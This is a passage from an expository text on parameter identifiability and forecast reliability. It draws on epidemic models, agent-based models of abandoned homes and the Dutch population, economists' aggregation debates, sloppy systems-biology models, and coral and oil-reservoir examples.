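A forecaster can look for such trade-offs by calculating a profile likelihood. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009) proposed this as a test of both kinds of identifiability in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*. The forecaster first finds the best fit with every parameter free. Then she fixes one parameter, say the infectious period at five days, refits all the others and records how far the log-likelihood has fallen from the best fit. She repeats this for six days, seven days and so on, and plots the fall in log-likelihood against the infectious period. The values for which it falls by less than 1.92 form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

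She has to refit the other parameters when she changes the infectious period. If she kept β at 0.2 and shortened the infectious period from ten days to five, growth would fall from 0.1 to zero and the model would fit badly, which would make the infectious period look well determined. When she lets β rise to 0.3 and adjusts I(0), the model fits well again.

A sharp valley in the plot means the data determine the parameter. If the plot is flat, other parameters can fully compensate for any change in this one, and the problem is structural, so more data of the same kind will not help. A shallow valley that stays below the threshold on one or both sides indicates a practical failure, which longer or cleaner data might fix. Plotting the refitted values of the other parameters shows which of them are compensating.

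Shayak and colleagues drew a version of this plot for New York, using squared error instead of likelihood. They fixed the infectious period at values between 2 and 30 days and refitted R0, the starting number of infections and the scale of the counts. Over a wide range of infectious periods, the typical error stayed near 6 per cent of the size of the data. R0 rose almost linearly with the infectious period, as it does in the town's three parameter sets.

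Whether that plot counts as flat depends on the assumed noise. The 25.6-day fit has an error of 5.9 per cent and the 2.9-day fit 6.4 per cent. If the 84 daily errors were independent and normal, the fits would differ by about 7 units of log-likelihood, enough to reject the shorter period in favour of one that is implausibly long for Omicron. But the counts are seven-day averages, so the series contains closer to 12 independent observations. The difference is then about 1 unit, which is too small to tell which period is right.

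### Results as models become more complex

Profiles are hard to compare across many models, so *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number, the Practical Identifiability Index. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the upper and lower ends of a parameter's 95 per cent confidence interval. An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower. The paper calls a parameter tightly constrained when its index is below 0.1 (a ratio under about 1.26) and poorly constrained when it is 1 or above.

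Karami and colleagues tested the index on simulated epidemics with known parameters. For each model, they added random noise to the model's output, fitted it to the first part of the series and calculated confidence intervals by refitting it to 300 artificial data sets generated from that fit. They repeated the procedure 500 times. The table gives some of their results for the least noisy data, with the index in brackets. SEIAR is an SEIR model with an added group of infectious people who have no symptoms and never appear in the counts.

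| Model | Parameters estimated | Parameter shown and true value | Interval from 20 observations | Interval from the longest series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 1 | Growth rate, 0.14 | 0.127 to 0.151 (0.07) | 0.139 to 0.141 (0.00) |
| Generalised logistic | 3 | Final size, 20,000 | 12,766 to 991,896 (1.89) | 20,000 to 20,000 (0.00) |
| SEIR | 1 | β, 0.5 | 0.471 to 0.523 (0.05) | 0.500 to 0.500 (0.00) |
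| SEIR | 2 | β, 0.5 | 0.328 to 1.479 (0.67) | 0.496 to 0.504 (0.01) |
| SEIR | 3 | β, 0.5 | 0.293 to 8.731 (1.46) | 0.477 to 0.519 (0.04) |
| SEIAR | 4 | β for people without symptoms, 0.4 | 0.001 to 8.144 (3.89) | 0.031 to 0.540 (1.26) |

The three SEIR rows are the most informative because all three use the same model and the same true epidemic. With the other rates fixed at their true values, 20 observations determine β to within about 5 per cent. When the recovery rate and the rate of leaving the exposed stage are also free, the upper end of the interval for β is 30 times the lower end. A simple model can have the same problem. The final size of the generalised logistic curve remained poorly constrained until the data reached or passed the peak.

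Long series solved most of these problems. Of 135 combinations of model, noise, parameter and set of free parameters, 104 were tightly constrained and only one was poorly constrained. But in 27 of the 104, the narrow 95 per cent intervals contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time.

Parameters were harder to estimate from real data. Karami and colleagues fitted an SEIR model with unreported infections to 63 days of influenza cases from San Francisco in 1918. When they allowed for extra noise in the counts, the interval for the recovery rate extended to zero even when they used all 63 days, so the recovery rate's index was infinite.

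The simulations probably make the compartmental models look better than they would in practice. The researchers fixed the starting number of infections, I(0), and the population at their true values. The early counts determine the product βI(0), so knowing I(0) makes it much easier to separate β from γ, but the town's forecaster does not know it. On the other hand, some of the widest intervals run close to the limits the researchers set for the search, such as a million cases for the final size, so their exact widths mean little.

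The simulations also treat the errors in different observations as independent. But in a real outbreak, a few chance infections in the first week can bring the whole epidemic forward, so the counts stay above the expected curve for many days in a row. To study this effect, Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, simulated outbreaks among 1,000 people in which each infection and recovery occurred at random, and fitted the two SIR rates to each outbreak. They then estimated the uncertainty in the usual way, by adding independent noise to the fitted curve and refitting.

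The resulting 68 per cent confidence regions should have contained the true rates about 68 per cent of the time. With 10 per cent noise, they contained them between 0 and 28 per cent of the time, depending on the disease, and performed worst when R0 was low. Regions based on simulated random infections contained the true rates 63 to 77 per cent of the time. In one comparison, estimates of the transmission rate varied by 9.6 per cent across random outbreaks but by only 1 per cent with 10 per cent independent noise. Shifting the smooth curve in time and rescaling its height worked about as well as the full random simulation and took less computation.

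Part of the gap may arise because the fits adjusted only two rates, so they could match an early or late start only by changing those rates. A forecaster could estimate the starting number, I(0), as well, but that would bring back its trade-off with β. The problem is smaller in large populations with fast transmission, where chance matters less.

### SIR and SEIR fits to COVID-19 cases

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, published forecasts for Wuhan disagreed widely. In *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?* (2020), Roda, Varughese and colleagues argued that the main cause was non-identifiability in models calibrated to confirmed cases. They fitted SIR and SEIR models to Wuhan's confirmed cases by Bayesian calibration and compared them using AIC. The SIR model scored much better, and they concluded that a more complex model may not give more reliable predictions.

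*From apparent to true* describes a trade-off between the transmission rate and the ratio of confirmed cases to infections. Different combinations of the two fit the same data equally well but can lead to very different predictions. The SEIR model describes COVID-19 more accurately because it includes the disease's latent period, but the confirmed cases contained too little information to justify the extra stage. However, AIC is weaker evidence than a comparison of both models' forecasts with later cases would be.

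A similar comparison from South Africa gave a less tidy result. *Bayesian inference of COVID-19 spreading rates in South Africa* reports fits to confirmed cases up to 20 April 2020, scored by a leave-one-out error in which lower is better. The models allowed the transmission rate to change on up to two dates:

| Changes in transmission rate | SIR error | SEIR error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 517.72 | 464.69 |
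| One | 463.03 | 457.77 |
| Two | 448.00 | 459.94 |

The best model overall was an SIR model, but the SEIR model did better when the transmission rate could change only once or not at all. The latent stage may have been compensating for changes in behaviour that these simpler versions left out. An extra stage can therefore improve a score even if the data provide no evidence about the latent period. Leave-one-out errors also don't reliably indicate how well either model would have forecast May.

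### Remedies and their costs

The best remedy is usually to measure another quantity as well. When Karami and colleagues fitted all three SEIR rates to 30 observations of new cases, the interval for β ran from 0.29 to 6.56. Adding counts of the people currently infectious narrowed it to between 0.42 and 0.64. Also adding counts of recovered people narrowed it only a little more, to between 0.44 and 0.61.

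The town could similarly use a blood survey. After 5,000 reported cases, the forecaster could not tell whether 10 or 16 per cent of the town had caught the disease. A random sample of 1,000 people would estimate that share with a standard error of about one percentage point, so an accurate antibody test would distinguish between the two. The survey takes money and time, and it has its own errors. The added series in the simulations were complete, but a real health office may miss many of the people who are infectious or have recovered.

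An easier option is to fix some parameters from outside knowledge. *Delay-differential SEIR modeling for improved modelling of infection dynamics* reduces the number of fitted parameters from eight to three by setting the rest from separate data, such as statistics on severe illness and death. The paper reports that this made the remaining parameters easier to identify in a fit to the first 180 days of the pandemic in Germany.

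But the town's forecaster cannot tell from the fit whether a value she has fixed is wrong. If she fixes the infectious period at ten days when it is really five, she will still match the early counts perfectly, but she will estimate R0 at 2 when it is 1.5. Her confidence interval will also be too narrow, because the calculation treats the ten days as certain. The same error can affect quantities that the model computes but nobody observes, such as the number of carriers without symptoms. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, developed a way to measure how strongly uncertainty in the data affects such quantities.

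A forecaster can also merge or remove parameters. Preston and colleagues describe a method that moves the parameters in whichever direction changes the output least, until one becomes so large or small that the forecaster can drop it. Shrinking the latent period to zero turns an SEIR model into an SIR model. The simpler model may fit just as well, but the forecaster can no longer use it to answer questions about the latent period, such as how long people should quarantine after exposure.

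*Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for coupled biological populations* gives an example of merging parameters in a COVID-19 model that had separate latent and infectious periods before and after lockdown. Few cases were reported before lockdown, and the model's high likelihood depended on an implausibly long infection that suddenly became shorter when lockdown began. The researchers then required each period to have the same length before and after lockdown, which lowered the likelihood only slightly. But they acknowledged that changes in quarantine practice could really have shortened the time during which people infected others. If so, the merged model would have to represent that change in some other way, perhaps as a fall in the transmission rate.

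## What is lost when individual records are summed

If the town's health office had recorded who fell ill, the forecaster might be able to separate parameters that can't be separated with weekly counts alone. How much the records would help depends on how much people differ. If everybody in the town has the same chance of catching the disease this week, independently of everybody else, a list of patients adds no evidence about that chance beyond the week's total.

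Now suppose that the town's 10,000 children and 40,000 adults might face different risks. A weekly total of 500 cases is equally consistent with a risk of 1 per cent for everybody and with a risk of 3 per cent for children and 0.5 per cent for adults. The patients' ages would show which is right. The forecaster can ignore the difference as long as the two risks rise and fall together, but not if the schools are about to close. If closing them stopped all infections among children and changed nothing else, the weekly count would fall to 400 if the risks had been equal and to 200 if they had not.

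### An experiment with abandoned homes

Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, measured this kind of loss with a small agent-based model of a riverside settlement, where residents abandon their homes after floods. Each year, a resident leaves with probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁r + β₂v)))

Here r is the yearly frequency of floods at that home over the past ten years, and v is the fraction of neighbouring parcels that stand empty. A new resident moves into an empty home with probability α. The researchers set β₀ to −6, β₁ to 20, β₂ to 4 and α to 0.01, which gives these yearly chances of leaving:

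| Floods in the past ten years | No neighbouring parcels empty | Half of neighbouring parcels empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50% |

Losing half the neighbours has the same effect as one more flood. Records of individual homes can separate the two causes, because some flooded homes have neighbours and others don't. In a yearly total, a stronger response to floods can be mistaken for the influence of neighbours.

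Srikrishnan and Keller generated artificial data from this four-parameter model. They fitted both the true model and a three-parameter version without the neighbours' influence to data for 25, 50 or 100 parcels over 10, 25 or 50 years. For each combination, they used either the status of every parcel in every year or only the yearly number of empty parcels. The largest data set had 5,000 individual records, or 50 yearly totals.

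They compared the models by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, with each probability averaged over that model's prior. With individual records from 50 or 100 parcels, the evidence for the true model was at least strong (conventionally, a ratio above 20) after only ten years. Totals gave essentially no evidence for it, even from 100 parcels over 50 years. A second criterion, which estimates predictive accuracy, also showed no difference between the models when the researchers used totals.

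The totals also provided little information about some of the parameters. After 50 years of totals from 100 parcels, the posterior for the effect of floods, β₁, was still close to its prior, while individual records made it much narrower. Even with individual records, the estimates of β₁ and β₂ had a correlation of −0.66, because a weaker response to floods can offset a stronger response to neighbours.

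With only 25 parcels, even 50 years of individual records could not constrain the four-parameter model, and the false three-parameter model reproduced the data better. The researchers left these cases out of their Bayes factors because the estimates were unreasonably high. With more data, the effect of omitting a cause from the three-parameter model began to show. Floods cause every departure in that model, so it exaggerated their effect and overestimated the number of empty homes in later years. Adding parcels generally helped more than adding years.

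Srikrishnan and Keller used a binomial likelihood for individual parcels and a Poisson likelihood for totals, so part of the difference between the two calibrations may come from the choice of likelihood. Calibration to totals appeared to reproduce the number of empty homes better, but the researchers thought this was probably an artefact, partly because that calibration was fitted directly to the number they were plotting. Both calibrations reproduced years already used for fitting, so the experiment shows which data can reveal a model's structure, but not which would have given better forecasts.

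The evidence from individual records may also look stronger than it is. The likelihood in the paper's supplement treats a parcel's status in each year as independent, but an empty home has a 99 per cent chance of still being empty a year later, so one departure can count as evidence many times.

### Seventeen million Dutch agents

A forecaster may have detailed records of a population but only totals for the outcome. In *Country-Wide Agent-Based Epidemiological Modeling Using 17 Million Individual-Level Microdata*, Hesam, Pijpers and colleagues studied this situation with a model of the first COVID-19 wave in the Netherlands. The model has one agent for each of the country's 17.4 million residents, and the agents travel among 380 municipalities and infect one another. Four free parameters, one for each phase of restrictions, represent behaviour such as distancing and mask-wearing.

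The researchers calibrated the model to national hospital admissions from 13 to 27 March 2020, about 15 per cent of the data, and used it to predict the rest of the wave. Two weeks of admissions seem too few to determine four such parameters, especially those for later restrictions, so it is unclear to what extent the rest was a genuine forecast.

One study ran its model with two populations. The first came from the national register, which records each resident's age, sex, work status, education and municipality. The second was synthetic, with the right number of people in each demographic group but a random municipality for each person. Using the register instead of the synthetic population reduced the error in local hospital admissions by 36 per cent in Eindhoven, 23 per cent in Groningen and 48 per cent in The Hague, an average of 36 per cent.

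This probably overstates the value of individual records. The published procedure picks each synthetic resident's municipality at random from the list, apparently without regard to its size. That would put about 46,000 people in every municipality, including The Hague, which has more than half a million. A public table of municipal populations would correct this without individual records. The study doesn't include a version with that correction, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from knowing each resident's characteristics and how much from knowing each municipality's size.

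Hesam and colleagues' national comparison varies only the number of people each agent represents, so they do not report how much the register improved the national forecast. Most of the improvement came from replacing one agent per 100 people with one per ten, which reduced the error in national admissions by 49 per cent. Moving to one agent per person reduced it by only another 1.7 per cent.

### The dispute among economists

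Economists have argued about the same choice since at least 1960, usually for firms or industries rather than people. That year, Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches published *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) recounts two cases from their article in which an equation for a total explained more than the equations for its parts. *The Grunfeld Data at 50* (Kleiber and Zeileis, 2010) traces the data behind one of them, which covered eight large American corporations from 1935 to 1954. Grunfeld and Griliches explained each firm's investment by its market value and its stock of plant and equipment, then fitted one more equation to the eight firms combined.

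Counting constants, the firms' equations together have 24 parameters and the combined equation has three. The three-parameter equation can still fit the total better, because least squares fits each firm's equation separately, and small errors that the firms share add up when the forecaster sums the predictions.

Suppose the error in each of 100 firms' equations has a part specific to the firm, with a variance of 1, and a part common to all firms, with a variance of 0.1. The common part makes up only 9 per cent of one firm's error variance. When the equations are summed, the specific parts largely cancel and contribute a variance of 100, while the common parts reinforce one another and contribute 100² × 0.1 = 1,000, or 91 per cent of the total error variance. A variable that captures the common part would barely improve any single firm's equation but would greatly improve the equation for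 the total.

Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, gives an example of such a common part. Opinions about an industry's health affect how much every firm in it expects to sell, and therefore how much each invests. An equation with only the firm's own output misses this influence, but an equation for the industry can pick up some of it, because those opinions probably depend on the industry's past output. Pakes also notes that Aigner and Goldfeld thought errors in measuring the explanatory variables were a more plausible explanation.

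An equation that benefits in this way can still mislead about individual behaviour. Pakes compared the past growth of 433 American manufacturing firms in four industries with their research intensity (research effort relative to output). Within industries, growth explained 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in research intensity, with a coefficient of about 4. Across the four industry averages, it explained 99 per cent, with a coefficient of 107. Four data points are very few, but the gap between the coefficients was far too large to be sampling error. A forecaster could use the larger coefficient to predict an industry's research intensity while the old pattern lasted, but it would give a badly wrong estimate of how one firm would respond to faster growth.

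The original comparison is also hard to reproduce. Kleiber and Zeileis found that the eight-firm totals printed in Grunfeld's thesis differ from the sums of his firm data, and that neither version reproduces his published estimates for the total. They suspect that he used General Motors data other than those he printed.

On the other side of the dispute, Orcutt, Watts and Edwards (1968), in *Data Aggregation and Information Loss*, emphasised the information lost when individual records are summed. One worry about their case was that units may behave differently, so pooling their records as a single sample might not make sense. A follow-up, *Should Aggregate Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969), concluded that disaggregated data remained important even when units behave differently.

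How much information is lost depends on how the records are grouped. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the precision of the slope depends on how widely that variable is spread. Averaging records in random groups of ten removes nine tenths of the information about the slope, because the group averages lie close together. Sorting the records by the explanatory variable before grouping them preserves nearly all of it. Feige and Watts (1972), in *An Investigation of the Consequences of Partial Aggregation of Micro-Economic Data*, therefore tried seven ways of arranging the records of nearly 5,400 American banks, with three levels of grouping and 20 regression models. The town's forecaster can't choose how to group her data, because they arrive already grouped by week.

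The better approach to predicting a total can depend on which parts are included. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, extended Grunfeld and Griliches's criterion to allow for errors that are correlated across industries, and applied it to British employment. The criterion slightly favoured a single equation for the total across 23 manufacturing industries, but strongly favoured separate equations across all 40 industries in the economy. In both cases, a statistical test firmly rejected the conditions under which summing loses no information, so that result alone did not show which approach would predict better.

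Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, proposed forecasting the total directly with an equation that includes the past values of its parts. Suppose a total has two parts, one that keeps 90 per cent of its value from month to month and another that keeps 10 per cent. When the total is 10, next month's forecast should be 9 if all of it belongs to the first part and 1 if all of it belongs to the second. An equation that contains only the latest total gives the same forecast in both cases. Hendry and Hubrich proved that including the parts' past values cannot make the total less predictable if the forecaster knows the true coefficients.

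In practice the forecaster must estimate the coefficients, and by the break-even rule each one adds variance. Hendry and Hubrich tested the idea on euro-area inflation, which they divided into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. For forecasts one month ahead, an equation that included an automatically selected subset of the parts was slightly more accurate than one based on past inflation alone, but an equation with all five parts was not. For forecasts twelve months ahead, a simple equation with only past inflation was the most accurate. Adding up separate forecasts of the parts did poorly at that horizon because shocks pushed several prices in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel.

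Later results were more favourable. In *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, Hendry and Hubrich (2011) analysed how estimation error and misspecification affect the comparison, and found that selecting variables can reduce the damage these cause. In the 2010 working paper of the same title, including disaggregate data improved forecasts in simulations, and forecasts of American inflation before and after 1984 supported the theory.

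All these economists assume that somebody has data on the parts. When the equation for the total forecasts more accurately, a forecaster with detailed data may do well to ignore them. This is mildly reassuring for a forecaster who has only totals, but it gives her no way to estimate a detailed model. She cannot use Hendry and Hubrich's method. She also cannot run Pesaran and colleagues' test of whether summing has lost anything, because it needs the industries' own figures. Only the half of Srikrishnan and Keller's experiment that used yearly totals matches her situation.

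### Running totals of cases

Health agencies also sum over time when they publish the number of cases since an outbreak began. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling papers and found 16 estimates of R0 for individual countries from case data with 95 per cent intervals. The typical interval was about 85 per cent narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts than in models fitted to separate counts, such as weekly ones. The comparison uses 11 models from five papers and five models from three others, which also differed in other ways, so on its own it is weak evidence about the cause.

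Running totals add no information to the weekly counts they are calculated from. They needn't lose any either, since subtracting each total from the next recovers the weekly counts. A forecaster gets false precision by fitting a model to running totals as though their errors were independent. If a clinic reports 20 cases too many in week three, every total from that week on is 20 too high.

Suppose a town averages 100 cases a week, with independent weekly errors that have a standard deviation of 20. From ten weekly counts, a forecaster can estimate the average with a standard error of 6.3. If she instead fits a straight line from zero to the ten running totals by least squares, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.1, but the true standard error is 6.8. Her interval is about 82 per cent narrower than the one from weekly counts, even though her estimate is slightly less precise.

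King and colleagues showed this problem in outbreak models. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, and chance affected who became infected. They fitted a model that left out chance to both the weekly and the cumulative counts, and calculated 99 per cent confidence intervals for R0 from its profile likelihood. The estimates of R0 were about right on average with either kind of data. But with cumulative counts, the intervals contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time.

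The fitted model understated uncertainty partly because it treated the errors as independent, and partly because running totals are smooth, which led it to attribute far too little noise to the reports. Its forecasts also left out chance in transmission, so they missed the way random infections multiply as an outbreak continues. In a forecast for Sierra Leone, a model with random transmission fitted to weekly counts gave a much wider range than a model without it fitted to cumulative counts, and the range grew with the horizon. The two forecasts differed in both model and data, so the running totals account for only part of the difference.

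The smoothness of summed data can also hide a model's faults. King and colleagues found that weekly cases in Guinea and Liberia fluctuated less from week to week than their fitted model implied, which suggested that the model was wrong. Maps of daily cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone showed local hotspots that shifted erratically, whereas the model assumed even mixing. National totals hide those hotspots, and running totals make the weekly fluctuations hard to see.

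Some researchers knew about the problem during the epidemic. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, which used data from 2014, warned against fitting to cumulative counts and instead divided the new cases between official updates by the number of days between them. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) used cumulative counts because no other data were available until relatively late in the outbreak, and because reporting errors sometimes made the running total fall, so subtracting one total from the next would have given a negative number of new cases. A forecaster with such data could still fit the running totals if the likelihood allowed for correlated errors and later corrections.

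Using separate counts doesn't guarantee that intervals will be wide enough either. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* put R0 in Guinea at 1.51, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.50 to 1.52. It fixed the incubation and infectious periods at estimates from a 1995 outbreak, which makes an interval too narrow whatever form the case data take. The noise model also affects the width. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* compares a Poisson model, in which the variance of a count equals its mean, with one that estimates the variance from the data. The two give identical point estimates, but the Poisson intervals are much narrower, and for influenza and COVID-19 they are indistinguishable from the estimate on a graph.

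## When forecasts are reliable although parameters are not

A forecaster may be able to forecast with a model whose parameters she cannot determine. An error in one parameter may offset an error in another in the past data. If the two errors offset each other in the same way in the forecast, she doesn't need to know either parameter's value. *Integrating Crop Growth Models with Whole Genome Prediction through Approximate Bayesian Computation* gives an example from agriculture. Several combinations of plant traits can produce the same yield, and someone predicting only yield doesn't need to know which combination a plant has.

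### The variance of a forecast

Suppose the estimates of a model's parameters are wrong by small amounts d₁, d₂ and so on. The forecast is then wrong by about g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, where each g is the change in the forecast per unit change in that parameter. Squaring this sum and averaging gives:

forecast variance ≈ gᵀCg = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢgⱼCᵢⱼ

Here g is the list of sensitivities and C is the covariance matrix of the parameters. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each parameter, and the other entries show how much the errors in each pair of parameters vary together. The formula covers only the error from uncertain parameters, not noise or bias.

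In a model with two parameters, a and b, the data might determine a + b with a standard deviation of 1 but a − b with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose the two errors are independent. Since a is half the sum plus half the difference, and b is half the sum minus half the difference, each has a variance of (1² + 20²)/4 = 100.25, and their covariance is (1² − 20²)/4 = −99.75. A forecast of a + b has sensitivities of 1 and 1, so its variance is 100.25 + 100.25 − 2 × 99.75 = 1. A forecast of a alone has a variance of 100.25, so it typically errs by about 10.

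A forecaster who used the two standard deviations but ignored the covariance would expect a + b to be wrong by about 14. The forecast stays fairly reliable if the quantity she has to predict changes slightly, but less so if it changes more. The standard deviation is 1.4 for a + 0.9b and 5.1 for a + 0.5b.

### Next week's cases and the final size

The town's three SIR parameter sets, which all make early cases grow by 0.1 per day, behave in the same way. Suppose 500 people, or 1 per cent of the town, have caught the disease so far. Running the SIR equations forward from that point gives these forecasts:

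| Infectious period | R0 | New infections next week | New infections in the fourth week | Infected at once, at the peak | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 3 | 494 | 3,150 | 15,000 | 47,000 (94%) |
| 10 days | 2 | 492 | 3,000 | 7,700 | 39,800 (80%) |
| 5 days | 1.5 | 487 | 2,730 | 3,200 | 29,100 (58%) |

A health office could not notice the difference between 487 and 494 cases, but by the fourth week the gap is about 15 per cent, and by the peak the number of people infected at once differs almost fivefold.

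The data determine β − γ, on which next week's cases mainly depend, but not R0 = β/γ, on which the final size depends. Near the ten-day set, R0 changes by 10 per unit of β and by −20 per unit of γ, so raising both rates by 0.01 leaves early growth unchanged but lowers R0 by about 0.1. This linear approximation becomes inaccurate for large errors. For example, lowering both rates by 0.05 leads to the 20-day set, where R0 is 3, but the approximation gives 2.5.

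The forecast horizon has the same effect in experiments on tumours. *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* reports that two models predicted growth well even though their parameters were poorly determined, because different parameter sets gave the same curve over a limited time. The generalised logistic model could fit the past data closely but was less useful for prediction.

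Even a forecast for the coming weeks can fail if conditions change. If the town introduces restrictions that halve β, new infections halve at once under all three parameter sets. They then rise by 2.5 per cent a day under the 20-day set, stay level under the ten-day set and fall by 5 per cent a day under the five-day set. Four weeks later, the highest forecast is about eight times the lowest. *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability* describes the same problem in drug research, where a model with undetermined parameters may predict sensibly near the conditions it was calibrated under but give an extremely wide range of predictions once a drug blocks a reaction.

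### Sloppy models

Many large models are sloppy, meaning that a few combinations of their parameters control almost all of their output. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes in living cells, such as daily rhythms and metabolism. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. They took each model's published parameter values as the truth and calculated how quickly its output changed as the parameters moved away from those values in every possible direction.

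Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how sharply the fit worsens along it. For a given loss of fit, the parameters can move a distance inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. In 16 of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters could move over a thousand times as far in the flattest direction as in the steepest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly between these extremes, with no clear gap separating the parameter combinations that mattered from the rest. Most directions also mixed many parameters, so the researchers could not simply sort individual parameters by importance.

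More data of the same kind can still leave many parameters poorly known. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely parameters could be estimated from 100 data points per parameter, each with an error of 10 per cent, if the model were exactly right. In most of the 17 models, many parameters would still have a 95 per cent interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

One of the models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its developers fitted 48 parameters to only 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter's 95 per cent interval spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model gave a narrow forecast of how active the protein ERK would be after the researchers stimulated the cells and blocked one of their signalling pathways. Experiments confirmed some forecasts of this kind.

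Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely somebody would have to measure each parameter to forecast ERK equally well. The forecast involved 24 of the 48 parameters, and all 24 would need to be correct to within about 25 per cent. If 23 were that precise and a single reaction rate was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the forecast became too wide to be useful. Leaving any one of about 18 of the 24 parameters that uncertain had the same effect, even though every parameter was still known more precisely than after the original fit.

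In the example with a and b, measuring each parameter separately reduces its standard deviation from 10 to 3. But the errors in separate measurements don't offset each other, so the standard deviation of the forecast of a + b rises from 1 to 4.2. Builders of agent-based models have the same problem when they take every value from published studies. Fitting the whole model to the town's totals constrains the combination of values that produces those totals, even if the individual values remain uncertain.

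These calculations assume that the model's structure is right. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can sometimes fit the data and forecast successfully, for example when one pathway with adjusted parameters reproduces the combined effect of two real ones. Sloppiness also depends on the data. An experiment that isolated each reaction could determine its rate, but a forecaster with only totals can't run such an experiment.

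### Forecasting a variable after measuring it

In *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023) tested how much a modeller can predict from partial data. They simulated a nine-parameter model of a chain of four proteins, in which each protein activates the next and the last one dampens the first step. They switched the signal on and off, recorded protein levels every hour with added noise, and fitted the model by Bayesian calibration with very broad priors.

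The model fitted only to the fourth protein's levels accurately predicted that protein's response to two very different patterns of stimulation, but its forecasts for the other three proteins were so wide that they contained little information. Adding data on the second protein made its response predictable too, and using data on all four made all four predictable. The individual parameters remained uncertain by about two orders of magnitude after the first fit and about one after the last.

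Data on the fourth protein alone tightly constrained only one combination of the nine parameters, and each further protein added one more. These combinations were mostly ratios of activation rates to deactivation rates, which probably explains why the fitted model could still predict the fourth protein's response fairly precisely when the researchers multiplied or divided each parameter by ten. Multiplying an activation rate by ten multiplies its ratio by ten, whatever the rate was. In the SIR model, the early data instead determine the difference β − γ, and the effect of halving β on that difference depends on how large β was. To predict the effect of a policy, a forecaster therefore needs to know which combination her data determine as well as how precisely they determine it.

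The past data must also come from a period when the parts of the system that matter later were active. When the researchers left the signal on for one hour instead of four, the range of forecasts stayed wide even with data on all four proteins. In a similar experiment with three masses joined by springs, the forecasts worked for only a limited time when the researchers had tracked just one mass.

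All the data came from the model itself, so these results show what is possible when the equations are correct. Grabowski and colleagues also tried incorrect equations. Adding two feedback loops that did not exist raised the number of parameters to 11 but did not visibly worsen the forecasts. Leaving out two of the four proteins cut the number to five and made the forecasts inaccurate, but their 80 per cent bands were about as narrow as those of the correct model. In a four-step chain, the last protein cannot respond until the earlier ones have, and the shorter chain lost part of this delay. Removing the only real feedback loop also produced inaccurate forecasts with narrow bands.

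### Removing parameters from a coral model

Grabowski and colleagues recommend keeping a detailed model when its structure is uncertain. A forecaster could instead remove the parts that the data cannot constrain, which makes the model faster and easier to fit. *Strategic model reduction by analysing model sloppiness* (Vollert, Drovandi and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a model of how quickly corals build their skeletons. The model has 20 unknown parameters, and the researchers had 16 measurements of growth under different conditions. Bayesian calibration strongly constrained only two of the parameters.

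Vollert and colleagues calculated which combinations of parameters affected the fit most, then looked for whole mechanisms that contributed little to those combinations. They found three, including a pump that moves bicarbonate through the coral's tissue, with seven parameters, and the diffusion of carbon dioxide through its cells, with one. Other mechanisms in the model had nearly the same effects as these two. Removing both left 12 parameters, and the smaller model fitted the measurements about as well. The Bayes factors did not strongly favour either model, and calibration took 6 hours instead of 13.2. When the researchers removed a mechanism that did affect the important combinations, the fit became much worse.

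The third weak mechanism was the exchange of chemicals between the coral and seawater. Vollert and colleagues kept it because ocean acidification affects the modelled coral mainly through this exchange. They suggested that the 16 measurements might not have captured the effects of acidification well enough. A purely statistical procedure could have removed the exchange and left a model that fitted the past but could not forecast the effect of more acidic water.

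The study compares the models only on the 16 measurements used to calibrate them, so it shows that eight parameters were unnecessary for describing those data, but not that the smaller model forecasts new conditions equally well. The shortened protein chain shows how a smaller model can forecast new conditions less well. Removing a mechanism is safer when another part of the model can reproduce its effect under both past and forecast conditions.

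### Three unknowns in an oil reservoir

Even in a model with few parameters, parameter sets that fit the data similarly well can give different forecasts. *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value* (Carter, Ballester and colleagues, 2006) studied a simulated oil reservoir with three unknown parameters. Even with a correct simulator, parameter sets that closely matched past production could forecast later production poorly.

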